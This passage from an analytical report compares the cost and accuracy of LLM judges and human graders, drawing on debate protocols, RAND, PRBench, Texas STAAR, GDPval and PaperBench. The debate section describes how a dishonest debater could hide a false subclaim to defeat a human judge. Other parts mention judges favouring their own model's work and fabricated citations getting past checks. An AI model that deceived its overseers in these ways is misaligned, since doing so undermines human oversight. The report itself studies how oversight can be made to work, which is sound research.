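Halving the error therefore still takes four times as many verdicts. Real variances are less uneven than in this example. Saha and colleagues report that, on the HelpSteer2 data, their method needed about half as many verdicts as the nearest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error. The method lowers marginal cost but may add latency, since the judge has to finish some verdicts before the method can choose where to allocate the next.

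In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026), who both work at the company Composo AI, measured how much averaging repeated scores can improve an LLM judge's accuracy. They used 1,753 questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2, each with one correct reply and three worse ones. The judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the correct one had the highest average, with ties counted as failures.

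| Judge | Method | Correct | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | one score, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | average of eight | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | average of eight, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | average of eight, added criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | average of eight, added criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |
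| GPT-5.4 nano | average of eight | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The added criterion is one sentence about what matters for that type of question. For mathematics, the judge was told to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. Writing five such sentences adds almost nothing to set-up cost, and their success fits RAND's finding that simple prompts work better than elaborate ones. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the buyer can get all eight from a single request and pay once for the text the model reads.

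Averaging several scores helped the smallest models most, and averaging three gave about 70 per cent of the benefit of averaging eight. The average of eight scores from GPT-5.4 nano was about as accurate as one score from GPT-5.4 and cost 40 per cent as much. Part of the improvement came from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent of questions when GPT-5.4 gave eight scores. Averaging may therefore help less on tasks where a judge passes or fails each answer separately.

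Lail and Markham also tried using the variance of the scores to decide which replies needed a stronger model. The version they tested on a small budget reached 74.9 per cent at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2 per cent at 1.2 times. Variance was only a weak sign of error, since a judge can be consistently wrong, with scores that hardly vary. Given one correct and one incorrect judgement, variance would identify the incorrect one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This doesn't contradict Saha and colleagues, who use variance to decide which averages need more scores.

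The RewardBench 2 examples were short, at about 576 tokens on average, and the judges ran with reasoning switched off. Averaging may not help as much on long reports, or with models that already reason at length before scoring.

### One rubric for many verdicts

Using a rubric more often lowers the set-up cost per verdict, even if writing it costs as much as before. In the earlier example, each research question required $1,680 of expert work. That adds $16.80 to each verdict if the rubric is used to grade 100 answers, and 17 cents if it is used to grade 10,000.

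A rubric can also be reused with a new judge. Perplexity released version 1.1 of the Decider on 5 October 2026, and two days later Rao and Callison-Burch ran it on all 5,003 items for about 6 cents, using the rubrics and human labels they already had. A team with a validated set of examples can test a cheaper judge at very little cost, without waiting for new human grading, as long as the task and the standard stay the same.

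### Letting a person settle one step

Cheaper tokens don't help much when a person has to make the final judgement and the work is too long to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives the example of training a model to draft legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every draft in full would cost too much. The paper proposes that two models argue about the draft so that a person needs to judge only a small part of it.

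In the simplest version of debate, model A writes out its answer with every step of its reasoning, and model B points to one step as a mistake. A human judges only that step, and the verdict decides which model wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a task of T steps, the debaters need computing in proportion to T log T, which is only somewhat more than T, while the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. They call the debate doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. After training, the models debate without a human judge, and the user accepts A's answer unless B objects.

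Human judgements vary, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flawed method. A must state how likely a human rater is to agree that the method is flawed, say three in four. If B objects, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if about three-quarters of them agree.

The number of human judgements now grows with K squared, where K measures how far small shifts in individual judgements can change the final answer. The method therefore saves human effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. A practical version would have to use far fewer samples and accept a weaker guarantee.

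The proofs assume that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument, that both models can accurately predict how humans would judge any step, and that human judgement is the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when raters are wrong about some questions.

Debate is harder when a claim splits into smaller claims, which split again, than when the argument is a single list of checkable steps. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an opponent who knows one is false can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol that reduces the problem by having the opposing model estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

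In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate how many human judgements such a debate needs. Suppose model A claims that most papers in a field support some method, and lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If most do not, A must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper drawn at random from A's list has at least a one-in-four chance of being false support. Checking ten random papers from the list would expose A about 94 per cent of the time. If A instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could reverse the result, and its opponent, B, would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, A loses immediately for making such a fragile argument.

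The inverse of that chance, ρ, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the argument splits d times before it reaches questions a person can answer, the number of human judgements is roughly proportional to ρ^d. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a full check would take about 970,000 judgements. With ρ at 4, the debate needs a small multiple of 64. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do substantially better. Doubly-efficient debate would need one human judgement here, but the models would have to work through the entire tree, which is usually infeasible.

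Debate thus lowers the human share of marginal cost, and the person judging finishes sooner because they read one clause instead of a whole contract. But it adds computing costs, because two models have to produce and examine the argument. All of these savings come from mathematical results rather than measured prices.

### Cheap verdicts and correct verdicts

Nearly all of these mechanisms make verification cheaper or faster, which supports the view that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. For example, a long contract gets easier to judge as it gets cheaper for a model to read it. But cheaper tokens won't make the effects of a diet appear sooner, since those take years, or make two editors with different tastes agree.

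The reply is that a cheaper verdict helps only if it is still the right verdict. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists low noise alongside speed and scale for this reason. Averaging removes only one kind of error:

*average squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of repeats*

A judge's bias is its average error. If a judge scores essays half a level too low on average and its scores have a variance of 1, the squared error is 1.25 for a single score and about 0.38 for the average of eight. Averaging more scores can't reduce it below 0.25. Saha and colleagues' method treats a judge's long-run average as the true score, so it can't detect bias.

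This problem can be large. On the ELLIPSE essays in Rao and Callison-Burch, human raters put 36.3 per cent of the scores in the top two of five levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2 per cent there. On HelpSteer2, a rule that gives every reply the same score costs nothing and was right 60 per cent of the time, more often than Jev or any of the language models. However, a cheap judge can still be accurate. The Decider, the cheapest judge, matched the ELLIPSE labels 51.0 per cent of the time, almost as often as one human rater matched the other (51.4 per cent). Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why it did so much better than the rest.

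Once verdicts are this cheap, correcting errors costs more than tokens do. Suppose a machine verdict costs 0.4 cents and a person has to redo 5 per cent of verdicts at $6.38 each. The average cost per verdict is then about 32 cents, nearly all of it for the person's work. Making the machine free would save 0.4 cents per verdict, while reducing the share redone from 5 to 4 per cent would save more than 6 cents.

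## Machine and human graders on short written answers

Short answers with an agreed rubric make it easiest to check whether a cheap machine grade is as good as a human one, because a person can grade dozens in an afternoon. In April 2026, Dev and colleagues compared machine judges with lay graders on such answers, treating expert scores as correct.

### Four datasets and five methods

The study used four datasets with existing human scores. Dev and colleagues drew 235 school essays from PERSUADE. BioTAQ contains 48 biology questions, which a small language model answered. TwistDNA contains agent logs of 70 attempts to order DNA. HarmBench contains 596 model replies to requests for harmful material, and three people judged whether each reply complied.

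A judge's error was the average distance between its score and the expert score, as a percentage of the scale's range. On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, an error of 10 per cent is half a point.

Dev and colleagues tested five ways of asking a model for a score:

- **Plain rubric:** the model gets the experts' rubric, the question and the answer in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the grader, detailed rules and examples.
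- **List of items:** the judge checks each item on the rubric in a separate request, and the points are the total.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights.
- **DSPy:** this software tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error on practice answers.

The last two methods needed practice answers with known scores. To save expert time, the team had one model write answers meant to earn a particular score and a second model grade them. The team kept an answer only if its grade matched the intended score, and an expert then checked the set for mistakes.

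These were the errors when GPT-4.1 was the judge:

| Dataset | Plain rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.1% | – | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | – | 12.2% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | – | 18.8% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 43.6% | – | 23.5% | 46.9% |

The team ran the same tests with GPT-4o, the mini versions of both models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the plain rubric had the lowest error in 14 and tied for the lowest in one. On the essays, metaprompting did about as well. The main exception was biology, where the three smaller models did better when grading one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent, perhaps because smaller models are less reliable when applying many criteria at once.

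Dev and colleagues think DSPy fitted its prompts too closely to the practice answers, which probably did not resemble the real ones. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had the same error with DSPy, 18.8 per cent, which suggests that the tuned prompt pushed them towards the same scores whatever the log contained. Similarly, four models had an error of about 44 per cent with metaprompting on HarmBench.

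Grading with the plain rubric takes one request per answer and no tuning, so it was the cheapest method, and for the larger models it was usually also the most accurate. But it still relies on a rubric written by an expert, which all four datasets already had.

### Lay graders and GPT-4.1

The three administrative assistants each graded a different 47 essays, so every essay had one lay score. For biology, Dev and colleagues recruited three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college courses in the subject. Each scored all 48 answers.

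| | Essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per grading run | 47 | 48 |
| Lay grader's time and cost | 5 hours, $300 | 4 hours, $240 |
| GPT-4.1's time and cost | 10 seconds, $0.19 | 16 seconds, $0.16 |
| Lay graders' error | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1's error | 13.4% | 12.0% |

GPT-4.1 was therefore about 1,500 times cheaper on both sets. It was 1,800 times faster on the essays and 900 times faster on the biology set. The times are for a whole batch, with many requests running at once, so they measure throughput more than the latency of one verdict.

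On the essays, all five models using the plain rubric had lower error than the lay graders. On biology, Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than the lay graders and the other four did better. Whether a cheap machine grader is acceptable can therefore depend on the model.

The accuracy gap is much less certain than the price gap. Using a regression that allowed for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3.0 points lower than the lay graders' on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. They calculated that a study of this size could reliably detect a gap of about 3.5 points on the essays and 8 on biology. So the essay result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial, and the biology result does not show that the two kinds of grader are equally accurate.

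The error levels are uncertain too. In one of the study's tables for the essays, the lay graders' average error is 13.2 per cent instead of 15.9, and GPT-4.1's works out at 9.5. GPT-4.1 has the lower error in every version, though. The essays come from PERSUADE, a public corpus, so GPT-4.1 may have seen some of them and their scores in training, which could have lowered its error. The biology questions are unpublished, so they don't raise the same concern.

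It is also unclear whether the lay scores reflect human judgment alone. Dev and colleagues write in one place that the instructions discouraged outside resources such as web search, and in another that they neither encouraged nor discouraged graders from using the internet or AI tools.

### The wage and the missing expert

Dev and colleagues repeated the calculation at the crowd-work rate of about $16 an hour. Assuming crowd workers took as long as the office staff, grading would cost $79.90 for the essays and about $64 for the biology answers. They report that human grading would cost 400 times as much as machine grading for biology and 726 times as much for the essays. The second figure looks like a mistake, since $79.90 is about 420 times the machine's cost of $0.19.

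A ratio of 400 is still very large, but at the lower wage it takes more essays to recover the set-up cost. A crowd worker would charge $1.70 per essay, so recovering the hypothetical $10,000 set-up cost from earlier would take about 5,900 essays, compared with 1,570 at the institutional wage.

The price also excludes the expert scores. At least two experts read each of the 235 essays, and even at the lay graders' wage and pace, those 470 or more readings would cost $3,000. GPT-4.1 can judge all 235 essays for about 95 cents. A team without existing expert scores would therefore spend almost its whole budget on testing the machine. Not all of this is an added cost of machine grading, because a careful buyer would also want to check lay graders against experts.

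The machine grading costs use July 2025 prices for immediate answers, after discounts for repeated text. Even if those prices were several times higher, the machine's marginal cost would still be far lower than the human graders'.

The larger limitation is that the study did not test any individual expert as a grader, because it used the experts' combined scores as the correct scores. It shows that GPT-4.1 was at least competitive with an administrative assistant, at a tiny fraction of the price. It cannot show how closely a single expert would have matched the combined scores, or what that expert would have charged.

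### Experts on legal and financial questions

*PRBench* consists of 1,100 questions about law and finance. A group of 182 professionals wrote both the questions and their rubrics, which have 10 to 30 criteria each. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, so an answer can lose points, for instance, for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

The team chose a judge using 101 tasks, each answered by both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Questions had about 18 criteria on average, so each expert and each candidate judge model gave roughly 3,500 yes-or-no verdicts.

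| Judge | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Macro F1, another measure of agreement, averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It falls when a judge misses cases of either label or applies either label wrongly. The two best models did slightly better than the other expert on kappa and slightly worse on macro F1, which is best read as a tie. The team chose o4-mini, the cheaper of the two models.

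This is better evidence for machine judging than the RAND comparison, because the human graders had professional qualifications and the model judges matched them. GPT-4.1 did well in both studies. But each verdict covered one narrow criterion, whereas a lawyer deciding whether a memo is good enough to send to a client has to weigh all the criteria together and notice problems the rubric leaves out.

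The rubric writers were told to make every criterion objective, so that most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid. But when two experts applied the criteria to the same answers, their kappa was only 0.59. Experts evidently find it easier to agree on what an answer should contain than on whether it does.

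The tie also depends on the work of professionals, who wrote and reviewed 19,356 criteria for the models to apply. Scale AI built *PRBench* and has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics make machine judging reliable. The benchmark supports the claim that, once experts have written a detailed rubric, a buyer can use a cheap model to apply it without losing agreement with experts.

### School examinations in Texas

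Texas uses machine scoring at far greater volume. In 2023 the state redesigned its school examination, STAAR, to include six or seven times as many written answers, and since December 2023 an automated scoring engine has scored most of them. Its makers program it using answers that people have already scored, and it looks for patterns in features such as spelling, grammar, paragraphing and meaning. It is not a general language model like ChatGPT.

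The engine scores every answer written in English, while people score all the answers to the Spanish version. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires at least a quarter of the English answers to go to human scorers as well. In spring 2024 the system worked as follows:

1. The engine gave zero to answers that were blank, too short or mostly copied, and no person read them.
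2. About 10 per cent of answers, chosen at random, went to people as a check on the engine.
3. Answers with unusual features, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, went to expert scorers.
4. The tenth of answers in which the engine had the least confidence also went to people.

When a person scored an answer, that score was final. The engine's makers also used the random sample to reprogram it during the test period, and then rescored everything. Both versions of the engine flagged answers for low confidence, so more than a tenth went to people for that reason.

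According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the reading and language tests produced 9,690,388 written answers. People scored 28.2 per cent, or about 2.7 million, with the share ranging from 23.6 to 37.5 per cent depending on the question. Among these answers, two people read each essay, and a quarter of the short answers received a second reading. The 2.7 million answers therefore needed roughly 4 million human readings.

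The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. An agency representative later told The Austin Chronicle that the number of scorers had fallen by almost 10,000 from about 15,000. The totals differ, perhaps because scorers were counted differently, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds, which is roughly what one would expect if people still read 28 per cent of the answers.

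The same representative put the net saving from 2023 to 2024 at about $9.8 million. The agency had estimated that using only human graders would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The first figure compares two actual years, while the second compares the new system with an all-human version of the new test.

If the whole $9.8 million saving came from the 7 million reading and language answers that only the engine scored, it would be about $1.40 per answer. The true figure is probably lower, because the engine also scores science and social studies. Many of the answers are only a sentence or two long, so a saving well below RAND's $6.38 per essay isn't surprising.

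In Texas, if people still score 28.2 per cent of the answers at the old price, even a free engine can reduce the cost of scoring by a factor of only about 3.5. A price ratio of 1,500 therefore does not make the examination 1,500 times cheaper. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, where human scoring corresponds to the part of a program that is not sped up.

Texas also has to set up the engine for new questions each year, because it usually publishes the old ones after using them. The agency says it programs the engine on 3,000 answers, each scored in two rounds. If it needs that many for every question, each question requires 6,000 human readings before the test begins. The spring 2024 tests had 24 questions, with an average of about 400,000 answers each, so this preparation was small compared with the volume. A school district with 2,000 pupils could not set up the same system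 for its own test, because it would have too few answers to train the engine.

### Accuracy and disputed scores

In spring 2024, the engine's scoring met the agency's standards for every question on the random sample. For short answers, those standards allow the engine to agree with the final human score less than two people agree with each other, by up to 5.25 per cent for exact agreement and 0.10 for quadratic weighted kappa. The engine's average score must also stay close to the human average. Cambium, which built the engine, carried out the evaluation, and the state monitored it daily. The engine did poorly on low-confidence answers, which suggests that it was sending the right answers to human graders.

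School districts have been less satisfied. Parents and districts can ask for a human rescore, which costs $50 unless the score changes. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and 35 per cent received higher scores. The year before, it submitted more than 4,600, and 43 per cent received higher scores. Across Texas, scores had changed on nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 submitted tests (28 per cent) by the end of July 2025.

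These percentages are not the engine's error rate. Districts choose which tests to submit and have a reason to choose those they think scored too low. The rules also prevent rescoring from lowering a score. Suppose a second reader would give a higher score in 30 per cent of cases, a lower one in 30 per cent and the same one in the rest. The first reader would have no overall bias, yet rescoring would raise 30 per cent of the scores and lower none. Some of the submitted answers were also scored by humans originally. The 21,600 tests were a small part of the more than 3 million reading tests that year.

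The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 of those tests for rescoring, and 85 per cent of the scores went up, nearly 40 per cent of them by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Ordinary disagreement between readers would rarely produce a gap that large. A random sample of the third-grade essays, rescored by people who could also lower the scores, would show whether the engine was biased against those essays.

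A group of districts sued over the state's school ratings, partly because of the machine scoring. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), an appeals court ruled for the state. According to the opinion as quoted in The Dallas Morning News, a rescore can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not which of them was right. This limit, which applies to any test of a grader without an answer key, decided a legal argument in the case.

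A wrong score that costs less than a cent to produce can put a pupil in a remedial class or lower a school's state rating. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing to passing English after a rescore. In December 2025, 38 schools in Arlington received higher state ratings after people rescored their tests. Each appeal costs the district $50 and may fail. In Dallas, the fees for the 65 per cent of rescored tests whose scores did not improve would have come to about $176,000.

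Some corrections are not due to errors by the automated engine. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit after a review by content experts. Each answer was a word, number or phrase, and the agency said the engine had scored none of them.

### A comparison with experts and full costs

These three cases are only loosely comparable. RAND measured prices but had no experts to compare against. *PRBench* compared models with experts, but only on agreement. Texas has saved money, but its engine uses older technology and people still do a large part of the work.

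To find out whether a machine is cheaper than an expert at equal quality, a single study would need to test both on the same new answers. One panel of experts would set the reference scores. Other experts, lay graders and machine judges would then score the answers without seeing the reference scores. The organisers would record all the time and money spent, including on writing the rubric, training the graders, validating the machine and rechecking doubtful verdicts.

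The competing experts have to be separate from the panel because an expert's own score pulls the panel's average towards it. A cheaper solution is to compare each expert with the average of the others. RAND's biology data would already allow this, since three biologists scored every answer. For each biologist, the team could measure how far that person and GPT-4.1 each were from the average of the other two. The comparison would still need figures for how long the biologists took and what they were paid.

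The useful result would be the cheapest way to reach a given level of error with each kind of grader, including averages of several lay graders and mixed systems in which a person reads only the doubtful answers. The organisers would also have to calculate this for several volumes, from a teacher's 200 essays to a state's 9.7 million answers.

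## Machine and human graders on long professional and research work

A lay grader in the RAND study took about six minutes to grade a school essay. A slide deck, an engineering plan or an attempt to replicate a research paper can take a person hours to judge, and a machine judge also has far more material to process.

### Hours of expert comparison

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to test AI models on work that professionals do at a computer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one task on its web page *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, in which a touring band's sound technician has to draw a one-page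 plan of the stage showing every amplifier, microphone and monitor.

Work such as a stage plan has no answer key, so experts grade it by comparison. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and any reference files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explains the ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Grok's work sometimes included its name.

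Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That is nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, grading one model takes almost a full working year, and grading the seven models in the study takes nearly seven years.

Ranking several deliverables at once should reduce the grading time. An expert who ranks three models' work against the human version makes three comparisons but reads the request and reference files only once. The expert still has to open and check every deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how many deliverables a typical sitting covered, so 1,980 hours per model is a rough estimate. They report that experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a given task. Later comparisons on the same task were probably quicker.

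Patwardhan and colleagues price a 109-minute review at $86, using median wages for each occupation. Grading one model would cost about $170,000 if every comparison took that long, or about $94,000 at one hour per comparison. Graders this experienced would probably charge more than the median wage.

An expert took 404 minutes on average to produce a deliverable, time worth $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, or about four and a half minutes and 76 cents. A human review cost more than 100 times as much as GPT-5's deliverable.

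This largely cancels the benefit of using the model. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough:

*expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time*

GPT-5's work beat the human version 39 per cent of the time, so the expert would have to do the task in the other 61 per cent of cases. The expected time is 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, 109 minutes for judging and 0.61 × 404 minutes for the expert's own work, or about 360 minutes in total. That is only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. An instant and equally accurate judge would cut the expected time to about 251 minutes, which is 1.6 times faster than the expert alone. Making GPT-5 instant would save less than five minutes.

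The judge would have to be accurate, though. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 3 per cent catastrophic, for example because a diagnosis was wrong or the advice amounted to fraud. The time and cost estimates exclude the damage such a deliverable would do if a judge approved it.

### Agreement on professional work

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Its verdict is 1 if it prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then:

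*agreement = average of (1 − the difference between their verdicts)*

The automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. This five-point gap understates the difference, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 per cent. Measured from 50 per cent, the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that the experts achieved with each other.

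The experts disagree often enough that their verdicts are an uncertain standard. In the second look at GPT-5's losing deliverables, graders judged the model's work better than the human's in 23 per cent of ratings. This disagreement is partly why the benchmark needs nine comparisons per task.

The automated grader was less reliable on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Experts also agree with each other less about strong models' work, because it is harder to tell apart from a professional's. A developer testing a new model therefore gets the least reliable grades on the closest comparisons, which often matter most.

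The agreement figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often failed to grade or was likely to grade badly. The grader had no internet access, so it couldn't judge a task that required finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks in other languages. It handled sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts made some documents look different than they would to a person. Better software could fix most of these problems, but each fix would make the grader more expensive to set up or run.

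Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as faster and cheaper than human experts but not a full substitute for them, and they still recommend comparison by experts.

By 2026, machine judges were routinely grading GDPval tasks. Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks under the name GDPval-AA. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single machine judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026, so that no one model's quirks would dominate. It also rescaled its Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess, so that the human experts' deliverables scored about 1,000.

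In its November 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis gives the top three models 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856 points, with a margin of about 26 points either way. Under the usual Elo formula, a ten-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of comparisons, so the panel's results don't show which of the three is best.

A high rating shows that the machine judges prefer a model's work, but not that experts would. OpenAI's figure of 66 per cent doesn't show whether experts would agree with this panel, because it describes a different grader judging older models. The panel needs its own comparison with experts on work from the current leading models, because OpenAI's grader performed worst on work from leading models.

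Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company judges even longer work in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Machine judges mark each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, then compare pairs of submissions on the quality of their analysis and presentation. The panels combine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only one judge decides each verdict. This limits favouritism towards any one company's models without tripling the cost, but each verdict is noisier than an average of three judges would be.

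The judge that applies the criteria receives the submission but not the source files it cites. It is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but not whether the sources support them. This reduces how much the judge has to read, but a convincing false citation could get through. In a benchmark of legal work built with the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis also checks every deliverable against the source documents. A submission with a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it passes every criterion.

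### A rubric with hundreds of criteria

Research is harder still to judge, because someone has to check whether the code works and the results are right. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Its rubrics break each replication into smaller and smaller parts, down to individual pass-or-fail criteria. The 20 papers have 8,316 criteria in total, with an average of 416 per paper and a range of 69 to 1,963.

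Grading works as follows:

1. A program runs the agent's code on a clean machine and saves the results, so the agent can't simply type in the right numbers.
2. For each criterion, the judge model picks out the most relevant files if the whole submission is too long to read at once.
3. The judge reads the paper, the original authors' clarifications, nearby criteria and those files, then explains its reasoning and decides whether the submission passes.
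4. A program combines the verdicts into a weighted average, which becomes the replication score.

The judge rereads the paper for every criterion. For an average submission, it reads about 50 million tokens, or roughly 120,000 per criterion, and writes about 2 million. In the earlier essay example, the judge read 2,000 tokens in total.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and treated those grades as correct.

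| Judge | F1 score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | assumed perfect | $1,200 |

o1 was barely more accurate than o3-mini but cost more than twelve times as much. Some criteria were harder for the judges than others. o3-mini scored 0.94 when checking whether results matched the paper, but only 0.72 when deciding from the source code whether a method was correct.

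Starace and colleagues accept that their judge is less accurate than an expert, but the size of the gap is unclear because they treat the human grades as perfect. In *PRBench*, where two experts graded the same legal and financial answers, each scored only about 0.81 against the other on a similar measure. Experts grading research code might disagree about as much, in which case the judge's score of 0.83 would be close to the limit set by that disagreement.

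The $1,200 for a human grader is an estimate that assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour. It is probably low, because the team says elsewhere in the paper that experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt. Twelve hours also leaves less than two minutes for each of the 416 criteria, although the team designed each criterion to take an expert up to 15 minutes. At 30 hours, the human grade would cost $3,000.

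o3-mini was about 18 times cheaper than a human at the lower estimate and 45 times at the higher one, both far below the ratio of 1,500 that RAND measured on essays. o1 was only about 30 per cent cheaper than an expert who took 12 hours to grade, and would have been more expensive than one who took eight. So in early 2025 it was plausible to think machine judging was expensive for this kind of work, but only with the most expensive judge.

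Judging can also cost more than producing the work. A 12-hour attempt at one of the 20 papers by an agent running on o1 cost about $400 in model use. Grading the attempt with o3-mini added $66, about a sixth as much. Grading it with o1 would have cost $830, about twice as much as the attempt.

These prices are from March 2025. The same number of tokens would now cost about $12, before any discount for repeated text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap OpenAI model from the earlier comparison of judges. Luna's accuracy would need testing on these submissions before anyone could call it an equivalent judge.

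Starace and colleagues tried two ways to make grading cheaper. The first, PaperBench Code-Dev, checks whether the code looks correct without running it. This lowers the cost to about $10 per paper, but for the model they tested, scores correlated only weakly with those on the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The second merges the finest criteria into broader ones, so the judge makes fewer decisions. On one submission, this made grading ten times cheaper with only a small loss of accuracy, but the team also saw cases where it worked badly.

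*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a cheaper check, testing agents on a small part of Code-Dev with o3-mini as the judge. It explained that full evaluation takes a lot of computing power and time.

The rubrics were also expensive. Two engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the original paper's authors checked it. This took many tens of hours per paper over several weeks. At 50 hours and $100 an hour, a rubric would cost $5,000. If an expert could have graded without it for $1,200 per submission, compared with $66 for o3-mini, the savings from machine grading would cover the rubric after five submissions. However, an expert without a rubric might be less consistent, so the two grades might not be equally useful.

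### Grading by the person who did the work

A GDPval grader usually sees a task for the first time when grading it. Grading takes 109 minutes, which is 27 per cent of the 404 minutes needed to do the task. The ratio is similar for PaperBench, where a grade takes 12 hours and human participants spent up to 48 hours on a replication. At these rates, four human grades take about as long as doing the task once.

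The LessWrong proposal to test AI agents on engineers' finished jobs assumes a much lower figure, with each human grade costing 5 per cent as much as doing the task. This is a rough target rather than a measurement. The proposal's guideline is that all the human grading a task ever receives should cost about as much as doing the task once, which allows about 20 grades.

If a job took an engineer 40 hours, and grading an attempt at it takes her 5 per cent of that time, she would spend two hours on each attempt. A grader unfamiliar with the job who needed 27 per cent would spend nearly 11. Grading 20 attempts by AI agents would take the engineer 40 hours and the other grader 216.

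An engineer who has just finished the job is faster than a stranger, who spends much of the time learning about it. The engineer already knows what a vague request meant, which files matter and which obvious solutions don't work. The engineer can also compare each attempt with their own finished version and judge whether it would do as a replacement. A clear failure may take only minutes to reject, while borderline attempts take the most time.

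This advantage fades as the engineer forgets the details, so a grade a year later may cost almost as much as a stranger's. The engineer also can't grade blind, and may mark down a good solution because it takes a different approach. And because only one person did the job, nobody else has the same knowledge to check the verdict.

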